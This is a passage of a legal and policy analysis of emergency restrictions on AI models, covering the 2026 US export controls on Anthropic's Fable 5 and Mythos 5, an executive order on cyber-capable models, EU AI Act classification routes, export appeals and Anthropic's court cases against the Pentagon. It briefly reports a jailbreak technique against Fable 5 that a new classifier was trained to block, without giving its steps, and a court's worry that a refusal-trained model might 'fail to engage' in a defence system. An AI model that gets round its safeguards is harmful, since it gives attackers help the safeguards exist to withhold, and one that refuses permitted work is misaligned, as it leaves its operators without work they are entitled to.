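The main technical change was to Fable 5's safeguards, for which Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

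Officials had reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. They settled for a filter against one technique and Anthropic's promises to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks promptly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. If the first letter had asked for these things, the shutdown might have been much shorter.

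On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing his department's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026)). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give other partners access to Mythos 5, but it said it was still coordinating with the government on which of them could have it.

### Executive Order 14409

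Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump had set up a gentler procedure. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests of what AI models can do in cyberspace. A model above a set threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. The order seems to expect the NSA's director to decide whether a particular model has crossed it, too.

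Developers choose whether to take part. Those that do can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30-day limit covers only the time before the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to a separate Mondaq article (2026), which also points out that the order has no criteria for choosing partners. Because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, a model that could help design a biological virus but was useless to hackers would not be covered.

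The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing them. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the June controls a "stark contradiction" of that promise. The controls went against the promise's spirit, but the clause limits only that section of the order, and Lutnick relied on export law. Under another clause, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not use it to contest a designation.

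Almost everything else about the framework is secret. The deadline passed on 1 August without a published version, and five senators wrote to the administration for answers two days later, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to release it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

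Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that this is a licensing system in practice, because the government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else does. His best evidence is OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company released on 26 June only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman publicly called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI released the model generally after the administration approved it in July. An official had also told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration.

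The executive order left OpenAI free to refuse, but two weeks earlier the government had shown what it could do to a company that resisted. Conner is right about models with strong cyber skills, but two companies' experience in one month is weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

In one way the arrangement is worse for developers than licensing. According to a source close to Anthropic, the company had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5, and the government did not object. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had approved the release. A licence would have given Anthropic a document to rely on and some rules about when officials could revoke it.

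### Laws the government could use quickly

**Export control** is the fastest of the available powers. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department can send such a letter without publishing it or writing a general rule first. The department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, sometimes as a first step towards public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

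Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation allows licence requirements where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach certain countries' military intelligence services. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreigner.

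The bigger legal problem is whether using a chatbot involves an export. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's parameters or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that sharing a technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" the technology or its source code. The Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access is not a release. It had also published three opinions that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export. Congress has been considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have it.

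The department's best reply is that users can extract some of a model's abilities by distilling it into a model of their own. But the regulations do not treat showing a foreigner the machine-readable version of a program as an export, even though programmers can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued over the letter, but the controls ended a week later.

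**Emergency economic powers** come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Once the president has declared a national emergency over a threat from abroad, he can block many transactions in which foreigners have an interest. These powers cover services as well as goods, and American sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. But the Act does not allow controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Treasury, which enforces sanctions, has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter. The national emergency already declared over foreign threats to information technology was designed for imports.

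**The Defense Production Act** lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and require companies to accept contracts for the same purpose. LawAI's examples are rationing aluminium and copper during the Korean War and redirecting medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. The Act is better suited to increasing access to a product than to withdrawing it. A president might use it to give hospitals' security teams access to Mythos 5, or to reserve chips for safety tests. Withdrawing a product would be difficult because the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding it scarce, critical and essential to defence.

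None of these laws was written to stop a training run. Under the June letter, an American team at Anthropic could have kept training a successor to Mythos 5 as long as no foreigner had access to the restricted models. Export control is also weak against models that anyone can download, because the regulations exempt some widely distributed software and nobody can recall the copies. A moratorium would therefore need its own emergency power.

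### The thirty-day rule in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft treaty lets the Director-General change a threshold immediately in an urgent case. The change lasts 30 days unless the Executive Council extends it. For example, if someone published a method that cut the compute needed for training tenfold, the Director-General could lower the limit on training from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP the same day.

This power would be harder to abuse than Lutnick's. A threshold applies to everyone, so an official with a grudge against one company could not restrict that company without also restricting its competitors. The official who declares the emergency also can't extend it alone. The final text should stop the Director-General from getting around the time limit by issuing the same change again on day 31.

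An authority needs a power to restrict individual models, separate from any training threshold, because a threshold is poorly suited to dealing with a flaw in one finished model. Lowering the threshold would have done nothing about a jailbreak of Fable 5, and it would have stopped many harmless projects. However, an official could more easily use a power over individual models against a company they dislike than they could use a threshold.

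A 30-day limit would also be too long for a popular product. The June controls lasted 18 days, so the limit would have made no difference to Anthropic.

### Safeguards for an emergency order

The June order lacked four safeguards that an emergency power should have.

| Safeguard | June 2026 | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Legal grounds, with almost no facts | The danger, the evidence, and what would end the order |
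| Narrow scope | Every foreign national, for both models | The specific danger, in terms the developer can carry out in time |
| Automatic expiry | None | 14 days, unless a second body extends it |
| Prompt hearing | Private talks with the government | Within three days, before someone who did not issue the order |

On 18 June, four members of the House sent Lutnick a list of questions that would work well as a template for written reasons. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asks what evidence the department had, who evaluated it, whether other models had the same capability, when officials first raised their concern with Anthropic, and what it would take to lift the order. An official with good grounds for the order could answer most of these questions in a page. Some evidence would have to stay secret because a public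 description of a jailbreak would help attackers, but the developer needs to see it to fix the flaw.

How narrow a restriction is depends partly on whether the company can apply it. A restriction on foreigners looks narrower than a complete ban, but Anthropic had no way to apply it that evening. Officials could have asked Anthropic what it was able to block before sending the letter. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it sent requests that the classifier blocked to an older model, Opus 4.8. A cruder version might have dealt with the danger on the first night by sending every request about security flaws to the older model, without disrupting anyone else's work.

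An expiry date forces officials to reconsider the restriction. To extend it beyond 14 days, the agency would have to use evidence from the hearing to persuade a second body that the danger remained, and the extension should also have an expiry date.

A hearing within three days is realistic. Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington two days after the order, but they had to negotiate with the administration that had imposed it, and by 16 June the talks were at an impasse. An independent examiner could have asked both sides to run Amazon's prompts on several other models and compare the results. If Anthropic was right, the comparison would have taken a few days and removed most of the case for the order. If not, Anthropic would have had little excuse for delay.

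The comparison also protects against companies that try to get a rival's product shut down by reporting a weakness their own product shares. There is no evidence that Amazon meant to do this, and its chief executive said he was worried about all frontier models, but the government restricted only Anthropic's.

### How much delay is worth accepting

People who fear abuse of emergency powers have good reason to cite this case. Three months before the order, the government had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record behind that label "slim". Secretary of War Pete Hegseth celebrated the June controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose them on other models with comparable cyber abilities, according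 to Lawfare. An official said this was because no other model had reached the level of Mythos. The warnings from Amazon and five other companies make it unlikely that officials invented the concern, but a grudge could still have made them quicker to act on it and slower to lift the controls.

Holding a hearing first could give attackers days to use a dangerous model. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model online does harm H a day, that withdrawing a safe one costs C a day, and that the chance the model is dangerous is p. Restricting the model before the hearing is better if p x H is greater than (1 - p) x C. If H is 100 times C, a chance of about 1% is enough.

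This is a strong argument for letting the agency act first, but it doesn't justify skipping a hearing afterwards. An official who dislikes a company can always claim that the chance is above 1%, so someone else has to check the estimate soon. H should include only harm that the order would prevent. If attackers can get the same help from a model they have already downloaded, withdrawing Fable 5 prevents very little harm and takes a useful tool away from the security teams that relied on it.

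The harm from acting too soon also depends on what the agency stops. In the invented driving-model case, the company would have needed 1,000 H100 chips for about 35 days if it had won its exemption. A 14-day pause halfway through would cost about $670,000 in idle chips, assuming rent of $2 per chip per hour, and the company could then resume from a saved copy. Delaying the publication of a model's parameters also usually does little harm, and publication can't be undone. The agency should be able to order either kind of pause on modest evidence. It should need better evidence to withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people, unless the possible harm is catastrophic.

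## Asking the agency for a ruling or a second look

Outside an emergency, a developer will usually go first to the agency that makes the classifications. The agency already has the file and the technical staff, and it can correct a mistake without involving a judge. Some developers will want an advance ruling on how the agency would classify a project before they start work on it. Others will ask the agency to correct a classification they think was wrong from the start. A developer may also accept that the original classification was right but want a new one because the system or the evidence has changed.

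### What each request needs

A developer that asks for an advance ruling has no finished system to test, so the agency must judge its plan. The plan should cover the base model, the training data, the amount of computing power, the site and the intended product. Thirty days would be a reasonable deadline for an answer, and the answer should bind the agency as long as the developer keeps to the plan. Few companies would commit tens of millions of dollars to a training run on the basis of a nonbinding answer. Advance rulings would also save the agency some work. A third of the businesses that applied for waivers in Pennsylvania didn't need one, and if the agency published a summary of each ruling, later developers with the same question wouldn't need to ask.

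To get a correction, the developer has to point to the error. Suppose a company reports a run of 8 x 10^21 FLOP and an official enters it as 8 x 10^22, which would require approval under the MIRI draft treaty. The same official can fix that in a day. A faulty test takes longer to correct because someone has to repeat it. A short deadline for requesting a correction, such as 30 days from the decision, is fair if the decision came with reasons.

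A request for reclassification should have no such deadline, because the relevant change may come years later. The developer needs to show what has changed since the last decision and why it matters. To prevent developers from repeating the same request, the agency could refuse to reconsider for a few months unless the developer has new results.

A new test of an unchanged model is harder to classify, because the official who made the original decision may have made no mistake on the evidence then available. The rules should expressly allow new evidence about an old system, or a developer could qualify for neither procedure.

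### The EU's route for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that are specific to the most capable models and could do significant harm across the EU. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

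The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before a large run starts, since they reserve computing in advance. They should report the estimate to two significant figures and explain how they calculated it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that adapts someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

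With its notification, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If it does this before training, the procedure works much like an advance ruling. The developer can submit forecasts of benchmark scores, and the European Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the model's architecture, the training data and the tools the model is likely to use. But the developer bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call into question the presumption that the model poses systemic risk. A forecast will rarely be that convincing, because nobody can reliably predict a particular ability before training.

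The Commission does not remove a model from the class because it has safeguards. It reasons that the model still poses the risks, which the developer must keep assessing and reducing. A moratorium should have the same rule. A thief may be able to remove the safeguards, so the agency should consider them when it sets the conditions of an exemption, not when it classifies the model.

Before rejecting a developer's arguments, the Commission sends the developer a draft decision, lets it respond and gives it access to the non-confidential parts of the file. The final decision includes reasons. Anthropic had nothing comparable in June 2026. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the Commission, and the developer must carry out the extra duties while it waits. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the developer, but the developer must notify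 the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

A slow answer does limited damage under the AI Act because the developer can keep training and selling the model while it waits. Under a moratorium, the project would be stopped until the agency answered, so the agency would need a deadline.

The European Commission can also designate a model that is below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria in the European Union's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* (2024) include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the dataset and the training compute. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must take the request into account but may decline to reassess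 the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait at least six more months before asking again.

This procedure does not help a developer that thinks the designation was a mistake, because the reasons have to be new. It is also unclear whether a new test result for an unchanged model would count as a new reason. An official could decide that the reason arose when the result came in, or that it is not new because the model had the same abilities all along.

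Developers have a right to ask for reassessment only if the Commission designated their model under this power. If a model exceeded 10^25 FLOP and the Commission rejected the developer's arguments, Article 52 gives the developer no express right to try again. This is odd, because "high impact" means matching or exceeding the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. A model that was near the frontier in 2026 could be well behind it in 2028, and its developer could still have the extra duties.

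A moratorium needs a fixed standard rather than one relative to the frontier, because a model does not become safer when a competitor overtakes it. And if the halt worked, the frontier would stop moving, so no restricted model could qualify for release by falling behind.

By early December 2026 there was no well-documented case of a developer using either procedure. The Commission had been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the Commission's first formal requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Officials asked some developers about safety and security, and more than 30 others about copyright and training data. The questions concern whether developers are meeting their duties, so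 the answers will reveal little about how the Commission handles a disputed classification.

Outsiders may eventually be able to detect a successful rebuttal, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a current list of models with systemic risk. If a model that experts believe took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is missing from that list, its developer has probably either persuaded the Commission or failed to notify it.

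### The US route for export controls

An American exporter that doesn't know whether a product needs a licence can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, to classify it. The export regulations give the Bureau 14 days to answer. An exporter can also ask for an advisory opinion on a particular sale, which the Bureau has 30 days to provide. An AI agency could probably match those deadlines when the answer depends only on a compute estimate, but it would need longer if it had to test a model.

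Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, anyone directly harmed by one of the Bureau's decisions can appeal to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads the Bureau. The appeal must arrive within 45 days of the date on the decision and include the full written argument. The Under Secretary does not ordinarily accept further documents more than 30 days after the appeal arrives, unless they answer a request for information.

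The appellant can ask for an informal hearing, which the Under Secretary may refuse. At a hearing, the appellant presents its case orally, using material that it or the department has already provided. The ordinary rules of evidence do not apply, and an appellant that asks for a transcript has to pay for it. The Under Secretary can consult anyone and consider any other information. Part 756 does not require the Under Secretary to show that information to the appellant, so the appellant may lose because of a document it had no chance to answer.

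The Under Secretary must decide within "a reasonable time" and give written reasons. The original decision stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary agrees to suspend it. Since Part 756 does not require the Bureau to publish its decisions, outsiders cannot easily find out how often appeals succeed or how long they take. The outcome matters a great deal to an exporter because federal law bars most court challenges to export controls.

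Nobody can use the appeal procedure to challenge a regulation, most penalties or most orders that deny a company its export privileges. Officials can therefore avoid an appeal by restricting a company's model through a regulation instead of a letter, which the company could probably appeal. A moratorium should let a developer contest how a general rule applies to its own system, even if it cannot contest the rule.

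An appeal probably would not have helped Anthropic. Part 756 covers actions by the Bureau, but the Commerce Secretary signed the letter that restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If Anthropic could appeal at all, the appeal would have gone to one of his subordinates. The restrictions also ended after 18 days, almost four weeks before an appeal would have been due.

The Entity List names foreign organisations that exporters may not supply with specified goods or technology without a licence. A listed organisation can ask for removal, and a committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides. The committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department can keep an organisation on the list after the others have changed their minds, unless more senior officials overrule it. Part 756 does not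 allow an appeal against the committee's decision on a removal request.

Removal can still be fairly quick when an organisation changes what it does. Sandvine, a Canadian company, was added to the list in February 2024 because the Egyptian government had used its technology to monitor and censor the web. It was removed that October, after it had begun withdrawing from dozens of countries. Sandvine won its removal by changing its business, so we can learn little from its case about how the committee treats an organisation that says it should never have been listed.

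Requiring unanimity for removal makes sense if wrongly releasing a system is much worse than wrongly restricting it, as it might be for an AI model that could help build biological weapons. For ordinary products, it would let an official from any department on the committee veto removal for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Asking about research under the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft has only an informal version of these procedures. Researchers and organisations may ask the Research Controls division to interpret or move the boundary of restricted research. The draft sets no deadline for an answer and does not require the division to give reasons. It also doesn't provide for anyone else to review the answer.

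Scher and colleagues call their research restrictions "narrowly targeted", but the division's answers would largely determine how narrow they were. Suppose the team with a new optimiser asks whether halving the compute needed for training counts as a "dramatic" reduction, and gets no answer for a year. A cautious team would abandon the work, while a reckless one might continue and claim that nobody had told it to stop.

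The division could commit to answering within 30 days and explaining its answer to the person who asked. Publishing these rulings is harder than publishing ordinary ones. If the division announced that a particular change to an optimiser was prohibited because it cut training compute in half, it would be telling anyone running a secret project what to try. It could instead publish the threshold it applied, such as a given percentage reduction in compute, and keep the method confidential.

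### The routes compared

| Route | Who may ask | Clock | Who decides | Effect while pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rebuttal | Developer of a model that meets the high-impact test | Notification within two weeks; no deadline for the decision | European Commission | Extra duties continue |
| EU reassessment | Developer of a designated model | At least six months after designation; no deadline for the decision | European Commission | Extra duties continue |
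| US classification request | Exporter | 14 days for an answer | Bureau of Industry and Security | Existing export rules apply |
| US appeal | Anyone the decision directly harms | 45 days to file; decision in "a reasonable time" | Under Secretary, or a Bureau official the Under Secretary chooses | Decision stays in force unless the Under Secretary suspends it |
| US Entity List removal | Listed organisation | No deadline for filing | Committee of several departments | Listing continues |
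| MIRI request for interpretation | Researchers and organisations | None | Research Controls division | Not specified |

None of these routes automatically lifts a restriction while the request is pending. That is the right default for a large training run, because a model trained in the meantime would still exist if the developer lost. It is harder to defend for a product people already rely on, especially when the agency has no deadline for deciding.

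### Days 40 to 70 of the driving-model case

In the hypothetical driving-model case, the agency refused an exemption on day 30 because the base model was general. The company's best response is to show that more training on driving would not make the model more general.

The company can begin without permission because the MIRI limits allow anyone to train with less than 10^22 FLOP. It runs a pilot of 9 x 10^21 FLOP, which takes 16 H100 chips just under a week. The new version makes 8% fewer mistakes than the base model at simulated roadworks. On 400 programming problems it scores 51%, against 52% for the base model, and on a test of planning laboratory experiments both score 38%. On day 40 the company sends these results to the agency and asks for reconsideration.

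These results are useful but far from conclusive. The pilot used only 0.3% of the compute in the planned run, and new abilities might appear later in training. With 400 problems, chance could also hide a small improvement in programming. The company should have admitted both limitations and proposed a way to deal with them.

On day 70 the official who refused the exemption refuses again, writing that the new results "do not change the fact that the base model is general". This is true, but the company was not disputing it. The official could have given the much better reason that a pilot of this size is weak evidence about a run more than 300 times as large. The company would then have known to propose a bigger test.

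The European Commission's approach to a similar question would have made this misunderstanding less likely. Its guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to turn speech into text. The model meets the compute threshold for a general-purpose model, but it falls outside the category if it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks. An official who followed this approach would ask both where the driving model came from and what the finished model could do. The driving model might still count as general, since it kept the base model's programming skills in the pilot, but the decision would depend on evidence that both sides could examine.

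By day 70, the company has spent twice as long on paperwork as the training run would take on 1,000 H100s, and it has heard from only one official.

### What a separate reviewer would add

People who review their own decisions tend to repeat them. Suppose the invented agency screens 10,000 systems and restricts 543 developers, who all ask for a second look. If the original officials repeat their first answer in 80% of cases and judge the rest afresh, they would release about 95 safe systems and one dangerous one, compared with 473 safe systems and four or five dangerous ones for the independent reviewers in the earlier example.

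Separate reviewers therefore correct five times as many mistakes, but each release is no safer, since both groups release about 105 safe systems for every dangerous one. Better evidence would improve that ratio. If the reviewers had a new test that caught 99% of dangerous systems and wrongly flagged 1% of safe ones, again with independent errors, they would release about 493 safe systems and, on average, less than one dangerous system. A reviewer should therefore have the power to order new tests as well as reread the file.

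The agency could use its own technical staff as reviewers if they had taken no part in the first decision and did not report to the official who made it. Internal review is quicker than going to court, and the reviewers would understand the tests. They might still be reluctant to embarrass colleagues, so the agency should publish how often they change a decision. The original official could still handle clerical errors, since he or she can correct them fastest.

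In the driving-model case, a separate reviewer would probably have noticed that the second refusal did not address the company's evidence. The reviewer could have suggested a monitored run of 9 x 10^22 FLOP, ten times the size of the pilot and 3% of the full project. The run would need ordinary approval but no exemption, because it is below the MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training. 1,000 H100s could finish it in about a day. If scores on programming and planning rose, the agency could refuse the exemption again, with results the company would find hard to dispute.

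## Challenging a classification in court

A judge is usually the first person outside the agency who can overturn a classification. Judges check whether the agency had the legal power to act, whether it gave the developer a hearing, and whether its evidence supports its reasons. They rarely try to decide whether a model is dangerous, and few have the expertise to do so. No court has yet ruled on an AI moratorium, but American judges have ruled on halts to drilling, construction and ordinary business, and in 2026 on the government's restrictions on an AI company.

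### Who may sue

Anyone who sues in a US federal court must have standing, which means a concrete injury that the decision caused and that a ruling could put right. A developer whose project the agency has stopped easily meets this test, but a customer might not, because the agency did not order the customer to do anything.

On 23 June 2026, Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued over the Commerce Department's June order, which had led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*, Legion said the order had cut off its developers in Canada and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond what the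 Export Control Reform Act allows. Anthropic had chosen to negotiate instead and was not a party to the suit.

Legion's case on standing was strongest for its Canadian staff, because the order required Anthropic to exclude foreigners. The government could have argued that Legion's American staff lost access because Anthropic chose to shut out everyone. Legion would have replied that Anthropic had no other way to comply that evening.

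*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped its claims days after news broke that the government had withdrawn the order, so no judge settled the point. If Legion had continued, the government would probably have argued that there was nothing left to decide. Courts make an exception for disputes that end too quickly to litigate and are likely to recur, but Legion would have had to show that it could reasonably expect another such order.

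Challenging a classification for being too lenient is harder still. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court required a threatened injury to be "certainly impending", although it has also accepted a substantial risk of harm. A citizen who fears that an approved model will cause a catastrophe shares that fear with everyone else and can't say when the harm will happen. Congress cannot abolish the constitutional standing requirement, but that requirement does not bind agencies. A moratorium could therefore let outsiders with relevant evidence contest an approval before an appeals office inside the agency, even if they could not go to court.

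### Whether the law allows review

Courts normally review federal agencies' decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a judge set aside a decision that is unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious". The Export Control Reform Act removes most of that protection for export control decisions. It exempts them from the APA's provisions on judicial review and from its usual requirements for public notice and comment (50 U.S.C. § 4821).

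Two kinds of claim can survive: that the government violated the Constitution, or that an official acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond any power Congress granted. The second is very hard to prove. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a company in Xinjiang argued that the Commerce Department had no power to put it on the Entity List over human rights abuses. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed to consider the claim but required the company to show that the department had violated a specific prohibition that was clear and mandatory. The company did not meet that standard when it asked for a preliminary injunction.

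Legion would have faced the same obstacle. It could have pointed to the department's earlier opinions that remote use of software is not an export, a good argument in an ordinary case. But a judge who thought the statute ambiguous would have had to rule for the government. A moratorium that relied on export law would leave most developers in this position, so a new statute should expressly allow ordinary judicial review.

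### How closely judges look

Under the arbitrary-and-capricious test, a judge asks whether the agency considered the important aspects of the problem and gave an explanation that fits the evidence. The judge is not supposed to substitute a different policy, but can still block a moratorium that fails the test. A federal judge blocked the deepwater drilling moratorium that the US government imposed after the *Deepwater Horizon* oil rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people.

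In May 2010 Interior Secretary Ken Salazar imposed a six-month moratorium on new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet and halted work on 33 exploratory wells. Hornbeck Offshore Services and other companies that supplied ships and services to the drillers sued. In *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium on 22 June because the reasons given for it did not justify its scope. The department's safety report seemed to define deep water as anything beyond 1,000 feet, and Feldman could not see how its studies supported a limit of 500. He also asked whether a fault in some equipment made it rational to assume that all rigs were dangerous. Several engineers who had reviewed the report had publicly opposed a blanket halt.

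The government appealed, and a higher court refused to suspend Feldman's order. On 12 July, 20 days after the order, Salazar withdrew the moratorium and issued another with a longer explanation. The new one restricted rigs by the type of equipment they used instead of by depth, but it covered largely the same rigs. He lifted it in October. Feldman held the department in contempt for defying his order, but an appeals court reversed that finding in 2012 because the order had not forbidden a new moratorium.

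Pennsylvania's Supreme Court was far less demanding in *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* (April 2020). The challengers to the state's business closures included a golf course and a legislative candidate's campaign committee. The court held that the governor could close businesses to slow the coronavirus without hearing each owner first, and that the waiver process gave owners an adequate opportunity to object afterwards. Three of the seven justices partly dissented, warning that some businesses might not survive a temporary closure.

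The majority ruled long before state auditors found that similar businesses had received inconsistent answers. That September, in *County of Butler v. Wolf*, a federal judge who saw more evidence of how the state had chosen businesses struck down the closures. The closures expired before an appeals court considered that ruling, so the court dismissed the case.

The courts in these cases differed in the law they applied as well as in their sympathy for the government. Feldman reviewed a federal agency's written record, while the Pennsylvania court applied a broad constitutional test to an emergency that was getting worse every day. An AI agency that has to give reasons will therefore face closer review than a governor with emergency powers. Judges would probably defer to the agency on a compute threshold, because the Supreme Court has told them to be most deferential about predictions at the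 frontiers of science. The agency would still have to explain why the rule covers so many harmless projects. MIRI's reason, that nobody can test a model's abilities before training it, is the kind of explanation Salazar's first order lacked.

A narrow statute also helps the challenger. In 2026 the D.C. Circuit set aside an Energy Department order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open, because Congress had reserved the emergency power for immediate threats to the electricity grid. The department had issued more than 40 such orders and extensions since May 2025. In *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026), Benesch expects courts to decide for themselves whether an emergency is genuine.

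### Anthropic's two cases against the Pentagon

The fullest court test of restrictions on an AI company concerns military contracts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, or he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without those restrictions.

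A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March his department designated Anthropic under two statutes. Challenges under each statute go to a different court, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March. The company claimed that the government had exceeded its powers, punished Anthropic for its public statements and given it no chance to respond.

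| Question | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No; the statute covers sabotage by an "adversary" | Yes; the statute covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No; it acted because contract talks failed |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No; nothing justified acting first | Yes; it could respond afterwards, and the matter was urgent |
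| Result | Designation set aside; permanent injunction | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found strong signs that the official reasons were a pretext. According to the court, the department prepared its factual case one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The official who wrote it called Anthropic hostile, then emailed the company two days later to say they were "very close" to a deal. The department first claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation, but by 24 March it was relying on the risks of future updates. Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector stated that the company has no access to a model once the military has deployed it, and the government did not dispute this. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors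 doing other business with Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 in upholding the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that no bad motive was required. He thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that, on the majority's reading, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

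The different wording of the statutes explains why the courts disagreed about the definition of a risk, but not why they disagreed about retaliation or urgency. Lin's view on urgency is more convincing. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that war with Iran began within days of the dispute, which is a serious reason to act fast. But the department allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, so it could have waited a week for Anthropic's reply.

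On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018. No decision had appeared by late November. Until one does, military contractors have to comply with the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld.

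Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government "only had to win once". Anthropic's victory in California spared it the wider bans, but one surviving designation is enough to keep it out of much defence work. A moratorium should therefore have one procedure for restricting a developer and one court for challenges. It should also define its terms carefully, because a developer may have nothing to dispute, even before a fair judge, if the law lets an agency prohibit any model that someone "could modify" to be dangerous.

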